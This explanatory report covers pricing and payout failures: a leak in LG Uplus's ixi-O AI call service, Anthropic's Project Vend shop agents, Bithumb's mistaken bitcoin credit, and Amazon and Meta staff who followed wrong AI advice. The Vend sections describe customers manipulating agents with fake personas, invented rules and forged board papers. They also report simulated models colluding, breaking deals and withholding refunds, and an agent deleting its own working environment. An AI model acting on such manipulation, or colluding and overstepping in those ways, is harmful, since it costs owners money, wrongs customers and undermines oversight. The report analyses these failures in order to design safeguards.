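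How much customers can do to protect themselves depends on what leaked. A bank can replace a card in a few days. Changing a phone number is more trouble, and someone whose address has leaked may have to move house. The people whose calls appeared in ixi-O cannot change what they said. ACMA knew of no harm from Telstra's listings, but it would not necessarily hear if an unwelcome visitor had come to someone's home.

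The company can at least find out who saw what. OpenAI searched its logs and combined several sources of data to identify the customers affected. Klarna did similar work, and within hours its estimate of affected customers fell from 90,000 to 9,500. LG Uplus knew how many strangers had seen the data of each of its 36 affected customers, and it phoned those customers or texted the ones it could not reach. Good records of who received which page make this much easier, but they should not contain the page itself.

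### How soon a company must report

LG Uplus reported the leak to South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, at about 9 a.m. on 6 December, 71 hours after learning of it. European law gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a data breach, as an analyst explained to Verdict after the Klarna leak. The 72 hours start when the company learns of the breach, so a company that takes years to notice can still report on time. Companies must also tell customers in good time if the breach puts those customers at risk.

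The commission does not appear to have published a ruling on ixi-O. In July 2026 it referred LG Uplus to the police on suspicion of obstructing a separate investigation into an alleged hack of a system that managed staff passwords, according to The Korea Herald's *KT fined W54b over data leak via illegal base stations*. Asia Today reported that LG Uplus had wiped or discarded some of the servers before the commission began to investigate. In Sweden, the financial regulator FI (2021) opened an investigation into whether Klarna had broken its duty of confidentiality as a bank.

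On the day LG Uplus announced the leak, the South Korean government said it would make a security certificate compulsory for mobile operators, large online platforms and public agencies. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea to tighten data-security rules after LG Uplus AI call-service leak* describes this as a response to a series of security failures, of which ixi-O was the latest. Certification may lead companies to manage their systems more carefully, but occasional inspections are unlikely to catch a wrong cache setting introduced one evening in December.

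South Korea has since tightened its deadlines too. From 1 October 2026, companies have to report a security intrusion within 24 hours of learning about it, according to a note by the law firm Hwawoo (2026). The new deadline would probably not have applied to ixi-O's leak, which was an internal mistake and not an intrusion. Leaks from internal mistakes are fairly common. Of the 447 leaks reported to the commission in 2025, 62% came from hacking, 25% from staff errors and 5% from system errors, according to Asia Today. These figures leave out leaks that went unnoticed or unreported.

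Another change, in force since 11 September 2026, applies to personal data more generally. Companies that learn people's data may have leaked must now warn them without waiting for confirmation. Under a rule like this, Klarna might have had to warn 90,000 customers on the first afternoon, about 80,000 of them unnecessarily. Most people would lose only a few minutes to a false alarm, but an early warning could give someone with an unlisted number who is hiding from a violent former partner time to find somewhere else to stay.

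## Anthropic's office shop: an AI agent that sets prices, 2025

In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic put a language model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who soon discovered that they could often get a lower price just by asking. Customers talked the model into many of its wrong prices, whereas RepricerExpress's penny prices came from a fault that no shopper had caused.

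Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses.

### How the shop worked

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. An AI agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month, according to The Decoder. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and gave it these tools:

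- Web search, to find products and suppliers.
- Email, to order stock and ask for physical help. The messages went to Andon Labs, which restocked the fridge and also played the part of the wholesaler.
- A notebook, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.
- The chat program Slack, where customers could ask for products and haggle. Nearly all of them were Anthropic employees.
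- Control of the prices at the checkout.

### Below cost, on request or free

Claudius made its most expensive errors selling cubes of tungsten, a heavy and costly metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold some at a loss.

It also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some customers items for free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Anthropic employees had a standing 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of the customers. With 25% off, a shop makes money only if its normal price is more than a third above cost. An item bought for $8 and priced at $10 would sell for $7.50, a loss of 50 cents.

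Claudius agreed that the employee had a point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A rule in ordinary software stays in force until someone changes it, but an agent's decision may no longer be in the text the model reads before it answers the next customer. Anthropic said learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase.

Claudius also set a price too high, charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It kept the price after a customer mentioned this. When another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

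The shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770, according to Inc. Futurism, citing The New Yorker, reported that a sale of tungsten cut it by 17% in a single day. If the shop was still worth about $1,000 at the time, that day accounts for about $170 of the $230 loss.

Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. A price floor would have blocked the sales below cost, whatever the reason for them.

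### What Anthropic changed

The shop's second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, brought several changes but no special defences against manipulation.

| Change | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 | Better judgement in general |
| Stock records that always show what each item cost | Fewer sales below cost |
| A database of customers, suppliers and orders | Keeping track of who had ordered what |
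| A web browser, and an instruction to check price and delivery time before quoting | Fewer guesses |
| Links for collecting payment in advance | Less risk from customers who don't pay |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, as manager | Sales targets and control of discounts |
| A third agent, Clothius, to make T-shirts and other branded goods | Leaving Claudius to sell food and drink |

Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare as the phase went on.

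After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. For example, ten $2 discounts and one $20 refund a week would cost the shop $40, while two discounts and three refunds would cost it $64. The drop in discounts therefore does not show that the manager saved money, and Anthropic thought the shop might have started to make a profit despite the manager.

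Anthropic gave more credit to the required checks. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the cost and delivery time before it answered, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and Clothius made a decent profit on many of its products.

These judgements are plausible, but Anthropic could not test them properly because it made the changes at overlapping times and had no unchanged shop for comparison. With machines in several places, it could have given a manager to only some of them. Its employees had also begun to tire of haggling, which would have reduced discounts by itself. They were unusual customers because they worked at an AI company and enjoyed looking for ways to trick the agent. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less often, though a few would try much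 harder if they could profit.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

Seymour Cash approved nearly nine out of ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and turned down more than a hundred. In one message it set a rule of "No pricing under 50% margin", but Claudius could ignore the rule because the checkout did not block sales below that margin.

The two agents ran on the same model, so a request that got past one was likely to get past the other. Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad discounts will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones.

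An employee asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and another employee had to tell them. Anthropic's staff also sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent all night exchanging increasingly excited messages about "eternal transcendence".

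The problem apparently was not that the shop agent disobeyed its manager. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar group of three agents that worked together for months, and the company saw no case of a shop agent overruling or bypassing its manager. If the shop agent obeys, the manager's decisions matter more. A manager built on a different company's model might make different mistakes, but it would probably also have been trained to be helpful.

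### Everything for a dollar

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. At one of them, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" during which everything cost $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345 and that customers owed $40 for them. The cost estimate was about 35 times the total sales of all seven machines up to then.

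In the same sale, one customer ordered $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

Almost none of this was a real loss, because a special order costs the shop nothing until somebody buys the item. After someone questioned whether the offer was affordable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

Andon Labs also required a person to make the final purchase of expensive items. This step prevented a loss when people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, because nobody placed the order with a supplier. The incident was closer to fraud than to a malfunction. The step would not have protected snacks already in the fridge, since they had already been bought.

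### Seventy journalists

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let the staff try to make it fail. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three-week test in an article that To Vima reprinted.

The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and initially refused to make exceptions to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One took hours and more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price on the machine dropped to zero.

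Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The cap applied only to purchases, so it did not limit what Claudius gave away. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, which costs far more than $80, so either a person signed off on the purchase or the cap did not work. The machine was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the journalists returned the PlayStation.

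A week later Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash as Claudius's manager. The new version rejected price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story forged papers in which a board of directors suspended Seymour Cash's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again. Seymour Cash had no independent way to check the papers, such as a list of real board members.

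Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversations may have been the cause. As messages accumulated, the model had more text to process and could become less likely to follow its original instructions. If so, a shop could reduce the risk by starting a new chat for each customer and keeping the pricing rules outside the chat.

### Trials in 2026

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop open to the public, in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna, also built on Claude, runs the shop and manages its human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna started with $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

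Claudius had mostly charged too little, but Luna has overcharged at least once, asking $48 for a history book that normally costs $25, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left. High prices may have put off some buyers, but the rent alone was $7,500 a month, and the AI model cost about as much as the shop took in.

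Memory was also still a problem. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the staff, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agent needed a reminder of its own rules. Much the same had happened with the abandoned plan to end discount codes in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs now has software that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks them, according to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026).

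Agents seem to have become harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better with the original vending machine, and that agents perform best when the operation is simple.

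Newer models can also pursue profit too ruthlessly. In a simulated year of competition between vending machines, three models discussed prices by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, but it broke 11 agreements and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). If a shop pushes its agent towards profit to stop it from habitually giving discounts, the agent could overcharge customers or refuse them money they are owed.

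### One agent, thousands of customers

A persuaded discount and a catalogue-wide fault call for different safeguards.

| | Fault in a repricing tool | Discounts by persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Software changes thousands of prices at once | One conversation at a time |
| What staff may notice | Absurd prices and a rush of orders | Slightly lower profits |
| How to find the other errors | Search the price list | Read the conversations |

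The newsroom machine and the Happy Hour are exceptions, because in both cases a few messages changed every price. An agent that is allowed to reprice the whole shop can make either kind of error. Shops could let an agent negotiate single sales without letting it change every price.

In a small office, persuading the agent is slow and the losses are modest. If an agent served 5,000 customers a day and 1% of them persuaded it to take $20 off, the shop would lose $1,000 a day. If somebody published a message that worked and 20% of customers used it, the loss would rise to $20,000 a day. All customers deal with the same model, so a trick that works for one will often work for the rest. Human shop assistants differ more, and they can warn each other. A story about a British trader whose chatbot gave a customer 80% off comes from an anonymous post, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

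Customers may also use software to haggle. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent trained to bargain. In one example, it had a budget of $56 and bought an item for $30 from a seller agent whose cost was $23.24. The seller still made a profit. However, a buyer program would not get bored, as Anthropic's employees did, and it could repeat a 140-message campaign in many chats at once.

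Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation in 2025 because it had so few machines. It used other AI models to monitor the agents' remaining activity, but these were given only short stretches of messages and often could not determine whether an agent's statements were true. A large shop would have to rely on such monitors much more. It could also cap the daily total of discounts, refunds and credits. A cap of $2,000 would prevent most of the $20,000 loss in the example, but not the slower loss of $1,000 a day. To catch the slower loss, staff would have to compare the average discount with its usual level.

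The most reliable protection is to take the final decision on price away from the language model. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated test of AI agents that run online shops, does this with its suppliers. Fixed code decides each offer, and a language model only puts it into words. The paper's reason is that an eloquent agent could talk a supplier played entirely by a language model below its own minimum price. A shop could use the same design and send unusual requests to a person. Customers could still persuade the chatbot to promise something the code would refuse, and the shop might have to honour that promise, as Air Canada did. The code should therefore also check each message for prices before it goes out.

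Fixed rules don't necessarily make a shop perform much worse, either. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on running a network of vending machines, and four of them did worse than a simple rule-based program. This is only indirect evidence about pricing, because the program's rules were for controlling stock.

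## Bithumb: 620,000 bitcoins credited by mistake, 2026

On the evening of 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to pay 249 customers a total of 620,000 won, or about $420, in prizes from a promotion. An employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won, and ordinary software credited the customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion.

Bithumb held only about 43,000 bitcoins, so most of those shown in its customers' accounts did not exist. Some customers were still able to sell them. Bithumb recovered almost everything because very little had left the exchange before it blocked the accounts.

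### Thirty-five minutes

The promotion offered a "random box" containing a prize of 2,000 to 50,000 won. A customer due 2,000 won received 2,000 bitcoins, worth about 196 billion won at that evening's price.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 19:00 | Bithumb's software credits the bitcoins, each worth about 98 million won |
| About 19:20 | An employee notices the error |
| About 19:30 | The price on Bithumb hits a low of 81.11 million won, a fall of 17% |
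| About 19:35 | Bithumb blocks trading and withdrawals for the affected accounts |

These times come from Digital Today (2026), The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* and *Para yerine 620 bin Bitcoin verilmişti*, an article on the Turkish news site Haberler. Detection took 20 minutes and stopping took 15. The price reached its low about ten minutes after staff learned of the error.

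The Asia Business Daily reported in March that the employee found the error while looking at a test account in the promotion. Bithumb compared its records with its actual coins only once a day, on the day after the trades. Without the test account, the falling price would probably have alerted somebody before the next check, but more customers would have had time to sell.

*Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) puts the number of recipients at 249, based on data from South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) and the exchanges. Some reports instead give 695, which is the number of customers whose accounts Bithumb restricted. Bithumb may have included other participants in the promotion as a precaution.

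### Bitcoins in a ledger

An exchange like Bithumb keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets and uses a database, called a ledger, to record how many belong to each customer. When one customer sells a bitcoin to another, the exchange lowers the seller's bitcoin balance and raises the buyer's. Nothing moves on the blockchain, the public record of bitcoin transfers, until somebody withdraws coins. Banks and stockbrokers also use ledgers, since updating a ledger is faster and cheaper than moving the assets each time.

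Bithumb's software credited prizes by raising a number in the ledger, without checking whether there were coins to match. At the end of September 2025, the exchange held 42,794 bitcoins, of which 42,619 belonged to customers and 175 to Bithumb, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). The payout was almost 15 times that total and about 3,500 times what the company could properly give away.

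The total number of bitcoins on the exchange, as shown in Bithumb's app, jumped that evening from around 46,000 to more than 660,000. A lawmaker later asked the chief executive, Lee Jae-won, whether the system could have credited as many as 10 million, nearly half of all the bitcoins that can exist. "In theory, yes," he replied, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

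The ledger did not distinguish the bitcoins credited by mistake from the others, so a customer who withdrew one would have received a real bitcoin that belonged to somebody else. If the recipients had emptied the exchange's wallets, other customers would have lost close to 4.2 trillion won, or nearly $3 billion. Emptying them would probably have taken much longer than 35 minutes, since exchanges keep some of their coins in wallets that are not connected to the internet.

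### The right number in the wrong unit

A unit error is easy to miss because the number itself is correct. It can also be enormous, because it multiplies every amount by the ratio between the two units' values. One bitcoin was worth about 98 million won that evening.

A similar error had occurred in South Korea in 2018, when an employee of the stockbroker Samsung Securities entered a staff dividend as 1,000 shares per share instead of 1,000 won per share. The company's software credited employees with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist. Some employees sold theirs, and the share price plunged.

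Retailers can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a shop's software stores prices in pence and somebody uploads a list in pounds, a £12.99 game will go on sale for 13p. The software can prevent this by storing the unit with each amount and rejecting any entry in the wrong unit. At Bithumb, the software could have compared the entry, which was in bitcoin, with the promotion's plan, which was in won, and refused to pay.

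### Four missing controls

Bithumb had once required more than one person to approve a payout. The chief executive told parliament that this step had been lost during a system upgrade, so a single employee's entry was enough. A second approver would probably have noticed the error, but could have missed it by comparing only the figures, because the promotion's budget was 620,000 won and the payout was 620,000 bitcoins. An approver would have been much less likely to accept the payout if the screen had also shown its value in won, 60,760,000,000,000. After the upgrade, Bithumb could have tested whether the new system refused a payout with only one approval.

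A cap on each payout would have stopped the error by itself. No prize was supposed to exceed 50,000 won, and even the smallest payout was worth millions of times that. But the cap has to apply to the payout's value in won. If the software had only checked that the number was no higher than 50,000, all the payouts would have gone through.

A balance check alone would also have stopped the payouts, if it compared the ledger's total with the coins in the wallets. Bithumb held about 175 bitcoins more than it owed customers, so the first payout of 2,000 would have pushed the ledger's total above what the wallets contained. A check that compared each payout separately with the 42,794 bitcoins in the wallets would have allowed it.

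Bithumb also had no separate account for the promotion, which its chief executive called a failure at the design stage. If the prizes had come from an account that held 620,000 won and no bitcoin, and the software had not allowed overdrafts, the account could not have paid out any bitcoin.

Some of these controls would miss smaller errors. The table assumes that the promotion's account holds exactly 620,000 won.

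| Control | 620,000 bitcoins, as in February | One winner gets 2 bitcoins instead of 2,000 won | Every prize is ten times too large, in won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | May stop it |
| Cap of 50,000 won per payout | Stops it | Stops it | Stops only the prizes that should have been above 5,000 won |
| Ledger total compared with the wallets | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
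| Separate account for the promotion | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it once 620,000 won is gone |

The separate account is the most dependable of the four, because no mistake can make a promotion lose more than its budget. Staff have to fund it for each promotion, but this is far less work than recovering billions of won from customers.

### How the coins came back

Bithumb recovered 618,212 of the bitcoins, or 99.7%, by reversing the credits in its ledger. It did not need anyone's cooperation because the recipients had not sold or withdrawn these coins.

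Another 86 customers had sold 1,788 coins, an average of about 21 each, which was less than 1% of what the average winner received. Some may have been cautious, but they would also have struggled to sell many more, since these sales pushed the price down by 17%.

Bithumb could not erase these sales because other customers had bought the coins. It used its own assets to cover the shortfall in its wallets and asked the sellers to repay it. By 9 February it had recovered 93% of what they had sold, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Was there even a crime here?* (2026). The remaining 125 or so coins were worth about 13 billion won. Digital Today reported that sellers had moved roughly 3 billion won of this to their bank accounts and had probably exchanged the rest for other cryptocurrencies. By 10 March only 7 coins were outstanding.

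The fall in price also hurt customers who had nothing to do with the promotion. Some sold in a panic, and the exchange automatically sold the positions of others who had traded with borrowed money. Bithumb promised to pay the full difference plus 10% to people who had sold at the low prices, and 20,000 won to everyone who had been logged in at the time. Its compensation came to about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million, more than three times the value of the 7 missing coins.

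### Holding periods

A holding period is a delay between crediting an account and letting the customer use the money. It gives staff time to find an error while they can still correct it in the ledger.

If Bithumb had delayed withdrawals but not sales, the 3 billion won would not have reached the sellers' banks, but the price would still have fallen, because the recipients could have sold their coins to other customers on the exchange. A one-hour hold on both sales and withdrawals would have prevented the payouts and the price fall, since an employee noticed the error after 20 minutes.

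Holds are better suited to prizes, refunds and other money that the company itself pays in than to customers' savings. Few winners would mind waiting until the next morning for a $1.40 prize, but a customer trying to withdraw savings while the price is falling would mind very much. A shop could hold store credit in the same way.

South Korean law also bars exchanges from blocking withdrawals without good reason. In November 2026 regulators said they would let exchanges block withdrawals as soon as they suspected a hack, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported, but a payout error is not a hack. An exchange would probably have a stronger legal position if its promotion's terms announced the delay in advance. Bithumb wrote its procedure for such incidents into its customer terms in August, according to Edaily's *IPO 앞둔 빗썸, 사업·고객 관리 체계 손질* (2026). The exchange Quoine, which had relied on a separate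 website notice instead, lost in court.

### The customers who kept the money

Bithumb sued four customers in March 2026 for a total of about 714 million won. Some of those who refused to pay argued that the exchange had made the error and should bear the cost, according to CryptoPotato's *Costly Bitcoin Glitch Escalates as Bithumb Targets Holdout Users in Court*.

The argument is weak under Article 741 of South Korea's Civil Act. As summarised in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승* (Hong, 2026), anyone who gains from another person's property without a legal ground, and causes that person a loss, must return the gain. This applies regardless of who made the mistake. Bithumb had announced prizes of no more than 50,000 won, and nobody had a contract for 2,000 bitcoins. MediaWorld's buyers did have a contract for their €15 iPads, so that dispute was about what they should have noticed.

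Park (2026) reported in *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행* at the end of November that Bithumb had won three of the four cases and that all three judgments were final. Those claims were for about 5 million, 14.8 million and 194 million won. The fourth and largest claim, now about 430 million won, is due for judgment on 19 January 2027.

Repaying can cost customers more than they received for the coins. The head of the FSS said in February that recipients should in principle return the coins rather than cash. A customer who sold a bitcoin for 81 million won on the evening of the error would have needed about 105 million to replace it in April.

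Criminal liability is less certain. Courts convicted seven Samsung Securities employees who had sold the non-existent shares. But in 2021 the Supreme Court acquitted a man who had received bitcoin worth 1.4 billion won by mistake and moved it to another of his accounts, partly because cryptocurrency did not count as property under the embezzlement law.

### What the regulators required

The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which makes the rules that the FSS enforces, ordered a review of the country's five main exchanges. The news service MLex reported that all five held at least as much cryptocurrency as their ledgers showed. But three compared the ledger with the wallets only once every 24 hours, and none was adequately prepared to halt trading when the two did not match, according to the FSC's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset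 Exchanges* (2026). Most also had weak controls on payouts that staff entered by hand.

The FSC announced new requirements in April. They cover all four of the missing controls:

- A third party must check each entry for a payout, and larger payouts need more approvals.
- Software must block a payout if its unit or quantity differs from the plan.
- The exchange must compare its ledger with its wallets every five minutes, and a large mismatch must trigger an automatic kill switch.
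- High-risk payouts, such as prizes, must have separate accounts.

The five-minute comparison is weaker than a balance check before each payout, because the wrong credit is already in the customer's account when the comparison runs. Still, if the comparison and the kill switch had both worked in February, trading would have stopped by about 19:05 instead of 19:35. However, an automatic halt affects every customer, even when the alarm is false.

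The exchange Upbit had already been making this comparison every five minutes since November 2022, according to Lim (2026), in *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다*. By October 2026 all five exchanges did so at least that often. Bithumb has run its comparison every two minutes since May, so a mismatch would last one minute on average before the next check. The FSS inspected the new system in July and found that it had improved.

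The FSS had also inspected Bithumb several times before the error without finding these weaknesses. The agency's head told parliament in February that the standards for exchanges' internal controls were not legally enforceable. In October the agency was still preparing its penalty proposal. Bithumb's six-month partial suspension, which a court has put on hold, concerns money-laundering rules, not the payout.

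A bill the government published on 24 November 2026 would require exchanges to monitor customers' assets continuously. It would also require them to compensate users for losses from a hack or system failure, even without proof of negligence, according to The Block's *South Korea's draft crypto bill sets path for domestic ICOs* (2026). Parliament has not yet passed it. Bithumb compensated its customers without such a law, so the bill would matter more for an exchange that refused to pay. That exchange might argue that an error like Bithumb's was not a system failure, because an employee entered the wrong unit and the software processed the entry correctly.

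## Amazon and Meta: staff who followed an AI agent's wrong advice, 2026

In March 2026, an engineer at Amazon and an employee at Meta each followed wrong advice from an AI agent. At Amazon, the advice contributed to one of several failures of the shopping site. At Meta, it led to a change that exposed company and user data to staff who were not allowed to see it. Neither agent changed the system itself, so in both cases a person could have stopped the error.

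Amazon's largest failure that month apparently involved no AI. It caused about 50 times as many lost orders as the other failure with published figures.

### Two failures in four days

Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Figures for two of them come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV also reported on.

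| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No way to order, see prices or check account details, for nearly six hours |
| Orders lost | About 120,000 | An estimated 6.3 million, after North American orders fell by 99% |
| Other figures | 1.6 million errors | More than 22,000 user reports, according to Fortune (2026) |

On 5 March one authorised person changed a configuration, the settings that software reads when it runs. Amazon publicly blamed "a software code deployment". These may be the same change, since companies often send out new settings and new code through the same system.

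If the 99% fall lasted for the full six hours, Amazon lost about 17,500 orders a minute. The money lost is harder to estimate, because many customers who could not buy something on Thursday afternoon probably bought it that evening. Others will have gone to a competitor, and restoring the old settings does not recover those orders.

### Two accounts of AI's part

The Financial Times (FT) reported on a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to a copy of the article on SoylentNews. It also named new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards. The FT saw two versions of the note, and the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes.

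Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the real cause was that its systems had let a team's error spread further than it should have.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's correction covers a few outages in one week, while Roytburg writes that the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer types it in on an AI tool's advice. The deleted reference is still awkward for Amazon, but it may have been deleted because it was wrong.

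Amazon did not give the date of the wiki incident. It was probably 2 March, because reports on the 5 March configuration change do not mention an AI tool. NDTV links one of the outages to Amazon Q, the company's AI coding assistant.

Amazon's view that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is only partly convincing. A safeguard that stops one engineer's mistake from spreading would have worked whatever prompted the mistake. But the engineer might not have made it without the AI agent's advice, so it makes more sense to say that the advice and the lack of a safeguard both contributed.

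Separately, the FT had reported in February that AI coding tools caused at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS disputed this in a rebuttal that GeekWire called "unusually pointed". In one of the outages, in December 2025, the coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. In this case the agent took the action itself instead of advising staff. Amazon called the event "extremely limited" and said it affected one service in parts of mainland China.

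### The 90-day rules

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's retail technology, told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He announced what he called "controlled friction" for changes to its most important parts. For 90 days, stricter rules applied to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Engineers had to:

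- get two people to review each change before releasing it
- document the change
- put it through automated checks.

The FT also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. The denial is consistent with the 90-day rules if they covered every change to the 335 systems, with or without AI. A rule for every change is easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes only, because a reviewer often cannot tell whether an AI tool suggested a change.

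Two-person review works best when the release software refuses any change that lacks the required approvals. Knight Capital did not require a second person to check its technician's work, and a system upgrade removed Bithumb's second approval step. On 5 March, one person at Amazon could apparently change a setting that affected nearly every order in North America. A reviewer would have had a chance to question the change.

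Errors like the one from the wiki are harder for reviewers to catch. The change would have matched the advice, and a reviewer who consulted the same wiki or asked the same AI tool might have found no discrepancy. Documentation can help if the engineer has to record where the instructions came from, because a reviewer who sees that the source is a page last edited four years ago has a reason to ask someone.

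Reviews also take time. If each of the 335 systems has five changes a week and each review takes half an hour, two reviews per change would take 1,675 hours a week, the work of about 42 full-time engineers. Amazon employs thousands of engineers, enough to do this, but the work would fall mostly on the few people who know each system well. The company had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Several engineers told the FT that their units had more urgent incidents each day because of the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

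Fatigue does not affect automated checks, and they can run a change instead of just reading it. Before each release, a program could place a test order for an item in a known warehouse and compare the delivery date with the correct one. This might have caught the fault of 2 March. The same program could load new settings into a test copy of the shop and block the release if no order goes through. That would probably have caught the fault of 5 March, provided the test copy was similar enough to the real shop.

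The 90 days would have ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results or announced which rules it kept. After the outages, and probably while the rules were still in force, it expanded its engineers' access to AI by adding two more coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough*. In October, Terkowitz (2026) made public a memo to engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo predicts that AI will be "at the center of software engineering practice" and warns that any definition of good practice with AI will look outdated within a year.

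On Black Friday, 27 November, shoppers again reported trouble with Amazon's website and app. One tracking site counted 1,452 complaints in an hour, compared with the usual rate of about 62, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday*. Amazon had not given a cause that morning, and heavy traffic could explain some of the complaints, so they are poor evidence about the March rules. A fair test would compare the number of serious incidents per thousand changes before, during and after the 90 days, but only Amazon has those figures.

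### Releasing to one customer in a hundred

Reviews and automated checks act before a release, and some faults will get past them. A staged release limits what those faults can do. It usually works like this:

1. The release software picks a small share of customers, such as 1%. It can do this by computing a number from 0 to 99 from each account number and giving the new version to everyone whose number is 0. Each customer then sees the same version on every visit.
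2. It records orders, errors and page speeds separately for these customers and for everyone still on the old version.
3. After a set time it compares the two groups. If the new version is clearly doing worse, the software puts everybody back on the old one.
4. Otherwise it moves on to a larger share and repeats the comparison.

Under the damage formula, a fault that reaches 1% of traffic does a hundredth of the damage of a full release over the same period. At the rate Amazon lost orders on 5 March, a ten-minute fault would lose 1,750 orders at 1% of traffic, compared with 175,000 in a full release. The actual fault lasted six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

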